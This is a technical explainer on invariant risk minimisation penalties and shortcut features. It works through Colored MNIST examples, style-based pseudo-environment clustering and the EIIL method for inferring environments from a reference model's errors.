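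- the best local weight is $\rho_e$, so the regret is $(a-\rho_e)^2=0.01$ in both environments.

| | Colour, weight 0.7 | Shape, weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in environment 1 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Risk in environment 2 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Mean risk | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| IRMv1 penalty (sum of squared slopes) | 0.0392 | 0 |
| V-REx penalty (variance of risks) | 0.0196 | 0 |
| Regret penalty (sum of regrets) | 0.02 | 0 |

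All three penalties identify colour as the unstable feature, but their values are small compared with 0.24, the amount by which using colour reduces mean risk. A penalty weight of 1 would therefore not change which feature the model uses. With IRMv1, the objective is lower for shape only if $0.51+0.0392\lambda$ exceeds 0.75, which requires a weight above about 6.1.

That figure is for a colour weight fixed at 0.7. In training, the optimiser would adjust the weight to reduce the penalty, and how much this helps depends on the penalty. The next table gives the value of $\lambda$ at which the best colour predictor and the shape predictor have equal objectives.

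| Penalty | $\lambda$ with colour weight held at 0.7 | $\lambda$ once colour weight adjusts | Adjusted colour weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 0.69 |
| V-REx | 12.2 | 24 | 0.36 |
| Regret | 12 | 12 | 0.70 |

Under V-REx the colour penalty is $0.04a^2$, where $a$ is the model's weight on colour. The model can lower this penalty by shrinking $a$, so we need twice the penalty weight to make it switch away from colour. Shrinking $a$ doesn't lower the regret penalty, because the local classifiers can scale colour back up. Under IRMv1 the colour penalty is $4a^2-11.2a^3+8a^4$, which rises from 0.038 to 0.130 as $a$ shrinks from 0.69 to about 0.37, and only then falls towards zero. A model that relies on colour alone would have to shrink $a$ past this peak before a smaller weight lowered its penalty.

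These thresholds also depend on conventions that papers rarely highlight. Krueger and colleagues sum the risks instead of averaging them as in the objective above, which doubles the V-REx weight needed with two environments. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, average the squared IRMv1 slopes, which doubles the IRMv1 weight needed. Huh and Baidya use half the squared loss, which cuts the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties to a quarter but the mean risk only to a half. Both penalties therefore need twice the weight, while the regret threshold stays at 12. A penalty weight from another paper is of little use unless the loss and the averaging match.

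### Why a large weight still leaves some colour

A model can also mix the two features. Suppose the shape weight stays at 0.5 and we add a small colour weight $a$. The mean risk changes by $-1.05a+a^2$, while the V-REx penalty is $0.0225a^2$. For small $a$, the reduction in risk is roughly proportional to $a$ and the penalty to $a^2$, so adding some colour lowers the objective at any finite $\lambda$. The best colour weight is 0.16 at $\lambda=100$ and 0.022 at $\lambda=1{,}000$. At these levels shape still decides every classification, so the remaining colour weight may do little harm to accuracy on this task.

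Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, studied the same effect for a range of methods by expanding each objective around the point where the model ignores the shortcut. They predicted that reliance on the shortcut would shrink gradually under V-REx but not disappear, could fall unevenly under IRM, with sudden drops at large weights, and would fall at first under Group DRO before levelling off above zero. All three patterns appeared in their experiments with a simple two-layer model and largely persisted in small ReLU networks.

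The penalty began to degrade the stable features at smaller weights with 256 training examples per environment than with 8,192. Chance differences between small samples make even a stable feature look slightly unstable, and a large penalty weight magnifies these differences. A fine grid of weights is therefore worth trying, particularly for IRMv1, where neighbouring values may give quite different models.

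### Warm-up, then a raised weight

Training usually has two stages. The model first trains with a small or zero penalty weight so that it can learn features that predict the label. The weight then jumps to a large value, and the penalty selects among those features.

Starting with a large penalty weight is risky for IRMv1 because the model can get stuck near zero. A predictor that multiplies *shape* by $b$ has slope $2b(b-0.5)$ in both environments, so the summed penalty is $8b^2(b-0.5)^2$. This is zero at $b=0$ and at the correct value $b=0.5$, but positive in between. At $b=0.25$ it is 0.031, nearly as large as the penalty on the colour predictor. With $\lambda=1{,}000$, a model that starts from $b=0$ gets stuck at about $b=0.00025$, where its predictions are close to zero, although the objective is much lower at $b=0.5$.

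V-REx has no such barrier for a predictor that uses only shape, because the risks are equal across environments at every $b$. Krueger and colleagues nevertheless report that both penalties push a network towards constant predictions if applied before it has learned useful features. Early in training, the network's features probably mix shape and colour, so penalising one holds back the other.

Waiting too long is also a mistake. As with Group DRO, memorisation leaves almost no loss, so the risks become equal and the slopes vanish. When Krueger and colleagues trained a network on Colored MNIST with plain ERM, both penalties fell towards zero. At that stage the penalty can no longer distinguish a model that relies on shape from one that relies on colour and has memorised the training data.

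In their runs, the best time to raise the penalty weight was after about 100 epochs (passes through the training data), when the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on held-out data from the same distribution began to widen. They suggest using that gap as the signal, since it needs no data from the test environment. When they raised the weight, they lowered the learning rate in proportion to keep the larger loss from producing enormous steps. They describe the rule as a hypothesis because they derived it from the same Colored MNIST runs that support it.

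The settings in their paper vary widely between tasks, which suggests they transfer poorly. For variants of Colored MNIST, they drew penalty weights between 100 and 1,000,000 and raised them after 50 to 250 steps. For PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they settled on a weight of 0.1. For a simulated control task, they chose a weight of 1, applied after 10,000 steps.

Huh and Baidya use the *augmented Lagrangian method* instead of very large weights. It keeps the squared penalty at a moderate weight, around 10, and adds a term $\nu_e c_e(f)$ for each constraint, where $c_e(f)$ is the amount by which the predictor violates it, such as the IRMv1 slope. After each step, the method adds the remaining violation to the multiplier $\nu_e$, so a constraint that stays violated is penalised more and more heavily. They found this faster and more stable than increasing the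 weight without limit. The method only enforces the chosen constraints more exactly, so it can't help when a predictor that relies on a shortcut also satisfies them.

### Unequal noise between environments

V-REx assumes that a correct predictor does equally well everywhere, and Krueger and colleagues work out what happens when it doesn't. In their example a variable $X_1$ causes the label, and the label causes a second variable $X_2$:

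$$Y = uX_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = vY + N_2.$$

The noise terms are independent, with variances $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, and $X_1$ has variance $\sigma_1^2$. A predictor $\alpha X_1+\gamma X_2$ has risk

$$\big(\alpha+u(\gamma v-1)\big)^2\sigma_1^2 + (\gamma v-1)^2\sigma_Y^2 + \gamma^2\sigma_2^2.$$

If only $\sigma_2^2$ changes between environments, the risk stays constant only when $\gamma=0$, and minimising it over $\alpha$ then gives $\alpha=u$, the correct predictor, which uses the cause alone. But if only $\sigma_Y^2$ changes, a constant risk requires $\gamma=1/v$, and the best $\alpha$ is then zero, so V-REx at full strength predicts from the effect alone.

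Their experiments match the algebra. In one task with varying label noise, the mean squared error in the weights on the effects was 19.15 for risk extrapolation and 0.10 for IRM. Subtracting each environment's label variance from its risk did not solve the problem, and it worsened results on tasks with constant label noise. IRM still works when label noise varies because it depends on the expected label given the causes, which extra mean-zero noise does not change.

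The same thing can happen in classification when environments contain different shares of hard examples. Suppose shape has a correlation of 0.8 with the label in sharp images and 0.2 in blurred ones, and that 80% of the images are sharp in one environment and 20% in the other. The correct predictor gives shape a weight of 0.8 when the image is sharp and 0.2 when it is blurred. Its risks in the two environments are 0.48 and 0.84, with a variance of 0.0324, so V-REx penalises it more than the colour predictor above. Class-conditional matching also penalises it, because the average prediction for each class is more confident in the environment with more sharp images. The IRMv1 slopes and the regrets are all zero, so either of those two penalties is a better choice here.

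Their advantage is limited in two-class problems. If annotators flip more labels in one environment than in another, the expected label given the shape changes, and all four penalties will respond.

V-REx has an advantage over IRM when the environments contain different mixes of inputs. Krueger and colleagues varied the class balance, the choice of digits or the shades of colour between the two training environments of Colored MNIST, and V-REx beat IRM in every case. They also tried 340 random settings at each level of imbalance. At some of the high levels, no setting of IRM beat chance, while V-REx did in 2% to 24% of trials.

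Unequal difficulty is a particular concern for pseudo-environments built from a model's errors. This kind of partition deliberately groups hard and mislabelled examples together, so even a perfect predictor should have a higher risk in that subset.

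## Splitting by image statistics and style

The easiest way to build pseudo-environments is to measure some property of each image, such as its brightness, and group images with similar values. This assumes that the conditions under which images are collected, such as the camera, scanner or season, affect how they look.

Most of the published work comes from domain generalisation, where researchers train models on several environments, called *domains* (such as photographs and cartoons), so that they do well on a new one. Very little of this work uses an IRM penalty, and a split that suits another objective can be useless for IRM.

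### From a statistic to a partition

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a statistic that should respond to the recording conditions. Average brightness and contrast respond to exposure, a colour histogram to lighting, and the frequency spectrum to blur, compression and sensor noise. When no single number captures the difference, use the channel means and standard deviations of a network's early layers, explained below.
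2. Standardise each component by subtracting its mean over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise the component with the largest spread dominates the distances between images. If there are hundreds of components, reduce them first, for example with principal component analysis.
3. Divide the images. With a single number, cut at the quantiles so that the bins have equal size. With a vector, use k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats.
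4. Set the number of bins. More bins can separate more conditions, but each then has fewer images, and every bin needs enough examples of every class for a penalty to compare.

Two to four bins are a reasonable start. *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains* (Matsuura and Harada, 2020) varied the number on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and found no significant correlation with accuracy. The training data contained three true domains. An IRM penalty may be more sensitive to the number because it compares predictions with labels inside each bin, which requires estimating more from each one.

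### Why early layers are taken to carry style

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of maps, one per channel. Each map records how strongly a certain pattern, such as a diagonal edge or a patch of orange, appears at each position. For a map $x_c$ of height $H$ and width $W$, the two statistics are

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} x_{chw}, \qquad \sigma_c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}(x_{chw}-\mu_c)^2}.$$

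The mean measures how much of the pattern the image contains, and the standard deviation how unevenly it is spread. Both discard positions, so they lose most of the shape and layout information but keep texture and palette. The idea comes from style transfer, where giving one image the channel statistics of another makes it take on the other's style while its objects stay recognisable.

The choice of layer matters because early channels respond to small local patterns, while late channels respond to whatever separates the classes. *Test-Time Style Shifting* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2023) tests this directly. When a test image's statistics are far from those of the training domains, the method replaces them with the average statistics of the nearest domain. Without this step, a ResNet-18, which has four blocks of layers, averaged 83.1% accuracy on PACS. Replacing the statistics after the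 first, second or third block gave 83.6%, 84.6% and 84.4%. Replacing them after the fourth block gave only 20.2%, because the statistics there carry class information, which the replacement erases.

Matsuura and Harada found the same difference when they clustered images. With AlexNet, clustering on channel statistics gave 74.4% accuracy on PACS, while clustering on the raw outputs of an early layer gave 72.5%, barely above the 72.3% from ordinary training. Their clusters overlapped strongly with the true domains and only slightly with the object categories.

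Early-layer statistics still depend on content. A photograph that is mostly grass has high means in the channels that respond to green, whatever animal is in it. In the cow and camel example, these statistics would sort the pictures largely by background, which is the shortcut. This problem is hard to see in PACS because its domains differ so much in drawing style that style dominates the clusters.

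### What the studies do with their clusters

Matsuura and Harada recluster the whole training set at every epoch. They take channel statistics from two early layers, reduce them to 256 dimensions and run k-means. Since k-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, they renumber the clusters to match the previous epoch's assignments as closely as possible.

Their training objective is adversarial. A discriminator network is trained to predict an image's cluster from its final features, and the feature extractor is trained to make this impossible. Another term in the objective rewards confident class predictions. With AlexNet, the method reached 74.4% accuracy, compared with 73.6% when the first clustering was kept throughout and 74.1% when the true domain labels were used, so the inferred clusters worked at least as well as the true labels. The method helped much less on VLCS, which combines four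 collections of ordinary photographs, where the best result was 73.9%, against 73.4% for ordinary training.

An adversarial loss penalises any feature whose distribution differs between clusters, even if its relation to the label is the same in all of them, whereas IRM penalises a feature only if that relation changes. A sketch and a photograph of a dog differ in nearly every low-level feature, so the adversarial loss penalises many features, though none of them need be a shortcut that works in one domain and fails in another.

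This may be why IRM does poorly on PACS even with the true domain labels. Park and colleagues reproduce benchmark results for the larger ResNet-50 in which IRM averages 83.5%, V-REx 84.9% and ERM 85.5%. Since the true style labels don't help IRM on PACS, good style clusters can't be expected to help it there either.

Face anti-spoofing means telling a live face from a printed photograph or a replayed video. Kim and Lee (2021), in *Domain Generalization with Pseudo-Domain Label for Face Anti-Spoofing*, objected to the usual practice of treating each data set as one domain, since a single data set contains several kinds of attack. They made three clusters from channel statistics and trained by meta-learning, in which each update takes a trial step on two clusters and then also counts the loss on the third.

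When tested on four data sets in turn, their method achieved an area under the curve of 87.6% to 93.1%, which measures how well it ranks live faces above fakes. RFM, a similar method that uses the data set labels, scored 0.4 to 2.0 points higher.

Kim and Lee's choice of features would be risky for IRM. Some of the statistics come from a depth estimator, which they train to output a face-shaped depth map for live faces and all zeros for fakes. The average output of such a network nearly reveals the label, so clusters based on it may separate live faces from fakes. They do not report how closely their clusters match the classes.

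Park and colleagues use domains without adding a penalty. During training they move images of over-represented classes into the styles of other domains, and at test time they make the replacement described above. They mostly used true domain labels, but in one experiment they used three k-means clusters instead. With these clusters and MixStyle, which blends the styles of training images, their method reached 85.2%, compared with 85.0% with true labels at the same threshold for shifting an image.

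Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *What's in a Latent?*, compared six pretrained networks to find better features to cluster. They used normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the clusters are unrelated to a set of labels and 1 when they match it exactly. Good features for this purpose produce clusters that score high against the true domains and low against the classes. The table shows three of the networks. Two are diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step and whose training objective does not reward telling classes apart, and the third is a standard classifier.

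| Data set | Measured against | DiT (diffusion) | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | ResNet-50 (classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | domains | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| PACS | classes | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| VLCS | domains | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| VLCS | classes | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | domains | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | classes | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

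No network is best on every data set, so the choice of features needs checking on each one. On the wildlife photographs, where each camera is a domain, DiT's clusters match the animal more closely than the camera.

Their method, GUIDE, uses the clusters for almost the opposite purpose to IRM. It appends the centre of an image's cluster to the classifier's input features and then trains by ERM, so the classifier can adapt to the domain instead of being invariant to it. Average accuracy across five data sets rose from 63.7% for ERM to 65.9% for GUIDE with Stable Diffusion features. These gains are probably too high, because Thomas and Ghadiyaram chose the number of clusters by test accuracy.

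### Clusters combined with an IRM penalty

No published study appears to use bins of a style statistic directly as environments for an IRM penalty. The three closest studies use other kinds of clusters.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Coping with Change*, classify closely related categories, such as species of kingfisher, from a single pool of images. They run a soft version of k-means, which gives each image a probability of belonging to each cluster, and train with IRMv1 plus a term that compresses the representation. But they cluster features from the *last* layer of a ResNet-50, which carry content. With few environments, their results were close to those of Decorr, another partitioning method. With many environments, Decorr brought no improvement or did worse, which they suggest was because each environment had too few images.

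Li, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Representation via Decoupling Style and Spurious Features from Images*, use two sets of clusters. They form the first from early-layer statistics, as in Matsuura and Harada's method, and use it in an adversarial loss that removes style from the features. They then cluster those features to form the second set, which they use in the invariance penalty. For this penalty, they tried IRMv1 and BIRM. BIRM compares the shared classifier with the best local one, as the regret penalty does.

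The method uses two separate losses because its causal model treats style and unrelated objects in the picture as separate problems. With BIRM, the method averaged 84.4% on PACS, compared with 79.1% for ERM and 75.9% for IRM. Removing the invariance penalty lowered the result to 81.9%, and removing the adversarial loss lowered it to 82.5%. The penalty therefore helped, but the experiment doesn't show that style bins would work as environments for it.

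Outside images, *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025) runs k-means on the part of a graph's representation that the model treats as environmental. The training objective then encourages the label to be independent of the cluster given the stable features, which is the condition IRM aims for. The quality of the clusters is limited by how well the model currently separates stable from environmental features.

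### When the statistic measures the shortcut

Colored MNIST shows why splitting the data by colour fails when colour is the suspected shortcut. Pooling its two training environments gives a dataset in which shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. The split then puts the red images in one half and the green images in the other.

By Bayes' rule, a red image of a digit from 5 to 9 (shape 1) has label 1 with probability

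$$\frac{0.85\times0.75}{0.85\times0.75+0.15\times0.25} = 0.944,$$

and a green image of the same digits has label 1 with probability

$$\frac{0.15\times0.75}{0.15\times0.75+0.85\times0.25} = 0.346.$$

The relationship between shape and label seems to change completely between the halves. Colour is constant within each half, so the green half has no red images that could contradict the rule that red means label 1, and colour therefore looks perfectly stable.

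We compute the penalties as in the previous section, using squared loss and coding label, shape and colour as plus or minus 1. The table also includes the most accurate predictor on the pooled data, which uses both features.

| Predictor | Risk in each half | IRMv1 penalty | V-REx penalty | Regret in each half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, weight 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Colour, weight 0.7 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
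| Best use of both | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The regret penalty charges the invariant feature and lets the shortcut through. In the red half, the shape predictor outputs 0.5 and −0.5 where the average labels are 0.89 and 0.31. A flexible local classifier corrects both values, and the regret is the average squared correction:

$$0.675\times(0.89-0.5)^2 + 0.325\times(0.31+0.5)^2 \approx 0.31.$$

The weights are the shares of the two shapes among the red images. The green half gives the same result by symmetry.

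IRMv1 misses this because it tests only whether rescaling all the predictions would help. In the red half, the shape predictor's outputs are too low for both shapes. Scaling up would improve one output and worsen the other by the same amount, so the slope is zero. V-REx misses it because shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both halves, so the risks are equal.

None of the three penalties helps here. Under IRMv1 and V-REx, all three predictors have zero penalty, so the objective selects the one with the lowest risk at any penalty weight. The regret penalty selects the same predictor and also discourages reliance on shape. Training on the colour split therefore gives the ERM solution, which follows colour whenever colour and shape disagree, so its accuracy in the test environment is 10%.

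The colour measurement is still useful for Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-off group. Crossing colour with the label gives four groups. Two of them, red images with label 0 and green images with label 1, make up 15% of the data, and colour always predicts the wrong label in both. The colour predictor has a loss of $(1+0.7)^2=2.89$ in these groups and 0.09 in the other two. The shape predictor has a loss of 0.75 in all four. Group DRO therefore selects shape, and no mixture of the two features has a lower worst-group loss.

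Group DRO needs groups that isolate the cases where the shortcut fails, whereas IRM needs environments in which the shortcut is present but varies in reliability. If we can measure the shortcut, we can also create environments for IRM by splitting on whether colour agrees with the label. As we saw earlier, shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time in both subsets. Because this split uses the label, it is safe only when we already know that colour is the shortcut.

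### When the statistic tracks the true environment

In the favourable case, the statistic depends on the recording conditions and is otherwise unrelated to the label, the shape or the colour. For example, the two environments of Colored MNIST might come from two cameras, one of which takes brighter pictures, and a brightness threshold might put 30% of each camera's images in the wrong bin.

Each bin is then a mixture. Colour agrees with the label in

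$$0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.9=0.83 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.9=0.87$$

of the images. The gap in colour agreement has fallen from 0.10 to 0.04, while shape still agrees 75% of the time in both bins. In general, an error rate of $q$ multiplies the gap by $1-2q$. For a fixed colour predictor, the IRMv1, V-REx and regret penalties all depend on the square of the gap, so they shrink by $(1-2q)^2$, which is 16% here.

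| | True environments | Bins with 30% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Colour agreement | 0.80 and 0.90 | 0.83 and 0.87 |
| IRMv1 penalty, colour weight 0.7 | 0.0392 | 0.0063 |
| Penalty weight at which shape wins | 6.1 | 38 |
| Images per bin for a gap of three standard errors | about 225 | about 1,400 |

Splitting by a noisy proxy still pushes the model in the right direction, but it takes about six times the penalty weight and six times the data. At $q=0.5$, the bins are random halves, so the penalty vanishes.

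Experiments on text support the emphasis on the gap. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) inserted shortcuts into three text collections, using three causal mechanisms for each. In two of the mechanisms, the shortcut agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. When the shortcut reversed at test time, IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. They also report that in earlier work on whether one sentence follows from another, IRM helped little when the environments were natural text genres, but did better when researchers built the environments to differ in a known bias. Genre is the textual counterpart of style, so style clusters may also help little.

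The favourable case is also fragile, because a moderate class imbalance between the bins can outweigh the signal from the cameras. Suppose that objects with label 1 tend to be brighter, so that label 1 makes up 60% of the bright bin and 40% of the dark one, with everything else unchanged. The chance of label 1 given shape 1 is then 0.82 in the bright bin and 0.67 in the dark one. The total regret rises to 0.045 for the shape predictor but only to about 0.025 for the colour predictor, so the penalty is now lower for the shortcut.

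### Hiding the statistic from the network

Another difficulty arises because the network sees the same pixels that we used to make the bins. Let $g(x)$ be the bin of image $x$. Once we know the whole image, its bin adds nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\mid x,\,g(x)\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,y\mid x\,].$$

The predictor on the right has the lowest risk on the pooled data, and the equation shows that it also gives the correct expected label within every bin. Its regret and IRMv1 slopes are therefore zero. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, IRM has the same solution as ERM for any split computed from the image, and the colour split is the clearest example.

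With the two cameras, the network can give colour a weight of 0.66 in one brightness bin and 0.74 in the other. This lowers the risk only from 0.510 to 0.508, so ordinary training puts little pressure on the network to learn these weights. But they also remove the regret and the IRMv1 penalty entirely, so training with a large penalty weight favours them. The network then appears perfectly invariant while still relying on colour. This violates one of the assumptions behind Lin and colleagues' guarantee, that adding other features to a shortcut does not make its penalty vanish.

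This argument doesn't apply to V-REx or class-conditional matching, because the best pooled predictor can have unequal risks or unequal average predictions across bins. But those differences may arise only because one bin has harder images, so the two penalties don't solve the problem either.

A better remedy is to compute the bins first and then remove the statistic from the network's input. For brightness, this means rescaling every image to the same average. The bin then provides information that is missing from the input, as a recorded camera number would, so the calculation for the noisy proxy applies. Random changes of brightness and colour during training, which Matsuura and Harada use as augmentation, hide part of the statistic.

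Early-layer statistics are harder to hide from the network because it computes them itself. Subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, separately for each image, removes these statistics at that layer, but other traces of the camera, such as the grain of the noise, may survive. Training a small classifier to predict the bin from the processed images tests whether enough survives to matter, because if the classifier succeeds, the network can recover the bin too.

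## Splitting by a reference model's errors

In Colored MNIST, the best environments for IRM come from splitting the images by whether colour agrees with the label, which requires knowing that colour is the shortcut. Without that knowledge, the errors of a model that has learned the shortcut can provide the split. ERM relies on colour, so it misclassifies the images whose colour disagrees with the label. EIIL, developed by Creager and colleagues, uses this idea. Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, describes the method as exploiting standard training's tendency to learn shortcuts in order to find partitions that expose them.

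### The algorithm

1. Train a reference model, usually by ERM on the pooled data.
2. Freeze it and store its output for every training example. The search for environments needs only these outputs and the labels.
3. Give each example $i$ a probability $q_i$ of belonging to the first environment and $1-q_i$ of belonging to the second, starting from random values.
4. Adjust these probabilities by gradient steps to make the reference model's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
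5. Draw each example's environment from its final probability, which gives a hard partition.
6. Train a new model from scratch on this partition, with IRMv1 or another method that uses environments.

Invariant training changes the model to lower the penalty on fixed environments. Step 4 does the reverse, changing the environments to raise the penalty of a fixed model. With $q_i(e)$ for the probability that example $i$ belongs to environment $e$, and $N$ for the size of the whole training set, the quantity to maximise is

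$$\sum_e\left|\frac{d}{dw}\tilde R^e(wf)\Big|_{w=1}\right|, \qquad \tilde R^e(f)=\frac1N\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

For a two-class model with a single output, we can work out where this search should end. Let $g_i$ be the derivative of one example's loss when we scale up the prediction. With labels of plus and minus 1 and the logistic loss,

$$g_i = \frac{-y_i f(x_i)}{1+e^{\,y_i f(x_i)}}.$$

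Each example's contribution to its environment's slope is negative if the model classifies the example correctly, since a more confident prediction would lower the loss, and positive if it doesn't. The slope is a weighted sum of these contributions, so positive and negative ones cancel. The total magnitude of the slopes is therefore largest when one environment contains all the errors and the other all the correct answers. The squared loss gives the same result if the outputs lie between −1 and 1. A gradient search may stop short of this optimum, but it still moves towards a split by errors.

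The reference model must make errors on the training data, because if it classifies every example correctly, all the $g_i$ are negative and every partition gives the same total. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues trained the reference model for only one epoch and found that longer training made EIIL perform worse. They suspect that ERM concentrates on the background early in training.

The search takes little compute on large networks because it never updates them. On Waterbirds, the reference model and the search together added 0.4% to nearly five hours of training. The relative increase was larger on Colored MNIST, where ten complete runs took 6.6 minutes, compared with 2.2 for IRM. The search there took 10,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for the reference model.

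### Why agreement with the shortcut is the ideal split

Proposition 1 of the EIIL paper concerns a binary label $y$, a binary shortcut $z$ and an invariant feature $v$. It has two parts:

- If the environments differ in how often $y$ agrees with $z$, then a reference model that uses only $z$ violates the environment invariance constraint as much as possible.
- If the representation uses only $z$, then the environments that violate the constraint as much as possible are the examples with $y=z$ and the examples with $y\neq z$.

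The proof compares the expected label, given the model's output, in the two environments. When $z=1$, the label is always 1 in the environment where it agrees with $z$ and always 0 in the other, so the expected labels differ by 1, the largest possible difference. The same holds for $z=0$. The proof covers the first part only for this agree/disagree split. In the environments supplied with Colored MNIST, the difference for a colour predictor is only 0.1.

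The penalties show how much stronger the signal becomes. With the same squared loss and colour weight of 0.7 as before, the IRMv1 slope is $2a(a-\rho_e)$, where the correlation $\rho_e$ is now 1 in the agreeing subset and −1 in the disagreeing one:

$$1.4\times(0.7-1)=-0.42, \qquad 1.4\times(0.7+1)=2.38.$$

The squares add up to 5.84, about 150 times the penalty in the original environments. Shape still has a correlation of 0.5 with the label in both subsets, so its penalty stays at zero.

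| | Original environments | Split by colour agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of colour with label | 0.6 and 0.8 | 1 and −1 |
| IRMv1 penalty, colour weight 0.7 | 0.0392 | 5.84 |
| IRMv1 penalty, shape weight 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour penalty with risks divided by $N$ | 0.0098 | 0.255 |

The first two penalty rows use the average loss within each environment. EIIL's formula divides by the total sample size instead, which multiplies each slope by the environment's share of the data. The two slopes become $0.85\times(-0.42)$ and $0.15\times2.38$, or −0.357 and 0.357, and the sum of their squares falls to 0.255.

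Dividing by $N$ helps the search because a tiny environment then scores almost nothing. If we averaged within environments instead, a subset containing a single misclassified image would score about 5.66, almost as much as the complete split, so adding the other errors would barely raise the score.

A real ERM model also uses shape to some extent. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) calculated the most accurate predictor for this task and found that shape changes the size of its output, but colour always determines the sign. This predictor therefore misclassifies exactly the images whose colour disagrees with the label, which gives the same split as a model that uses only colour.

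The new partition also changes the ordinary part of the training loss. IRM usually gives each environment equal weight, so the 15% of images in the disagreeing subset get half the weight in the average risk. With this weighting, colour agrees with the label half the time and so doesn't help predict it, while shape still agrees 75% of the time. In this idealised case, the reweighting would make the model use shape even without a penalty.

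### A shortcut for large data sets

For large data sets, Creager and colleagues propose a binning heuristic that avoids the gradient search. It groups examples with similar reference outputs into bins, then splits each bin between the two environments so that their average labels differ as much as possible. This puts all of a bin's examples with label 1 in one environment and all those with label −1 in the other.

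The heuristic does not specify which class goes to which environment, and this can differ from bin to bin. Suppose the reference model is a pure colour predictor, so that there is one red bin and one green bin. There are then two optimal partitions:

- Put label 1 in the first environment for both bins. This sorts the whole data set by label and ignores the reference model.
- Put label 1 in the first environment for the red bin, and label −1 in the first environment for the green bin. This separates the reference model's correct answers from its errors.

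Both splits score equally well on the binned criterion, but sorting by label is useless for invariant learning because each environment then contains only one class. The same problem rules out the four Waterbirds groups as environments. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both classes, so the colour predictor's IRMv1 and V-REx penalties are both zero. Under the regret penalty, a local classifier can output the class label without looking at the image, so the regret equals the whole risk. This favours colour, with a risk of 0.51, over shape, with a risk of 0.75. Training with any of the three penalties therefore returns the ERM solution.

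Creager and colleagues present sorting by label as a solution, but add in a footnote that there are several global optima. They note that when the reference model is very confident and its predictions fill only a few bins, splitting by label is related to splitting by errors. They argue in an appendix that sorting by label also maximises the softened IRMv1 penalty, but the proof squares the terms separately for each bin. IRMv1 sums the terms over the whole environment before squaring, so terms from different bins can cancel, as they do here.

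In their experiments, the heuristic did separate errors from correct answers. On Colored MNIST, it reached 69.0% test accuracy, about the same as the gradient search. It also consistently produced the error split on a large set of online comments, so they dropped the bins and split by errors directly. Splitting directly is the safer way to implement the heuristic because it can't sort examples by label unless the reference model predicts only one class.

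### Results from 2021

The results below all come from the 2021 paper. The last column gives the result of a method that had the environment or group labels.

| Data set and measure | ERM | EIIL | With true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM) |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% (Group DRO) |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% (Group DRO) |
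| Adult-Confounded, test accuracy | 31.1% | 78.8% | not reported |

Only the Colored MNIST and Adult-Confounded experiments trained the final model with IRM. The other two trained it with Group DRO on the inferred environments, so they test the partition but not its use with an invariance penalty.

EIIL beat IRM by 2.9 points on Colored MNIST, which is about as much as results varied between runs (standard deviations of 2.7 and 2.3 points). Such a lead is still plausible, because the inferred environments differ far more than the original ones. Replacing the ERM reference with a hand-coded colour classifier gave 68.0%, so ERM was already close to an ideal reference model on this task.

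On Waterbirds, EIIL put most of the birds on unusual backgrounds in the same inferred environment. It closed about three quarters of the gap between ERM and Group DRO with true groups, and average test accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%.

The CivilComments result is weaker evidence for inferring environments than it appears. The task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the groups depend on which identities the comment mentions. Creager and colleagues chose the reference model that gave the final model the best worst-group validation accuracy. This was a constant classifier, which gives every comment the same label, so its errors are all the comments in the other class. The final model was therefore Group DRO with the class label as the group, and its 67.0% reflects the benefit of balancing the classes, not of inferring environments.

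Adult-Confounded uses census records to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. Creager and colleagues resampled the data so that 94% of the men and 6% of the women had the high-income label in training, then reversed these figures at test time. EIIL also beat adversarially reweighted learning, which scored 61.3%. That method trains a second model to find examples that need more weight. Creager and colleagues tried 20 random settings for every method and kept the one with the best test accuracy, so all the scores are optimistic.

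Another experiment on this data set separated the effect of the penalty from that of the reweighting. EIIL reached 79.8% accuracy. Without the IRMv1 penalty, but with equal weight on the two inferred environments, accuracy was 69.2%. IRM with randomly assigned environments reached only 17.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from the partition and the weights it implies, and the penalty added about ten points.

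### When the reference model learns the invariant feature

Creager and colleagues tested their main assumption by varying the label noise in Colored MNIST. More noise makes shape agree with the label less often, while colour agrees 85% of the time on average at every noise rate. When the noise is below 15%, shape predicts the label better than colour does, so an ideal ERM model follows shape.
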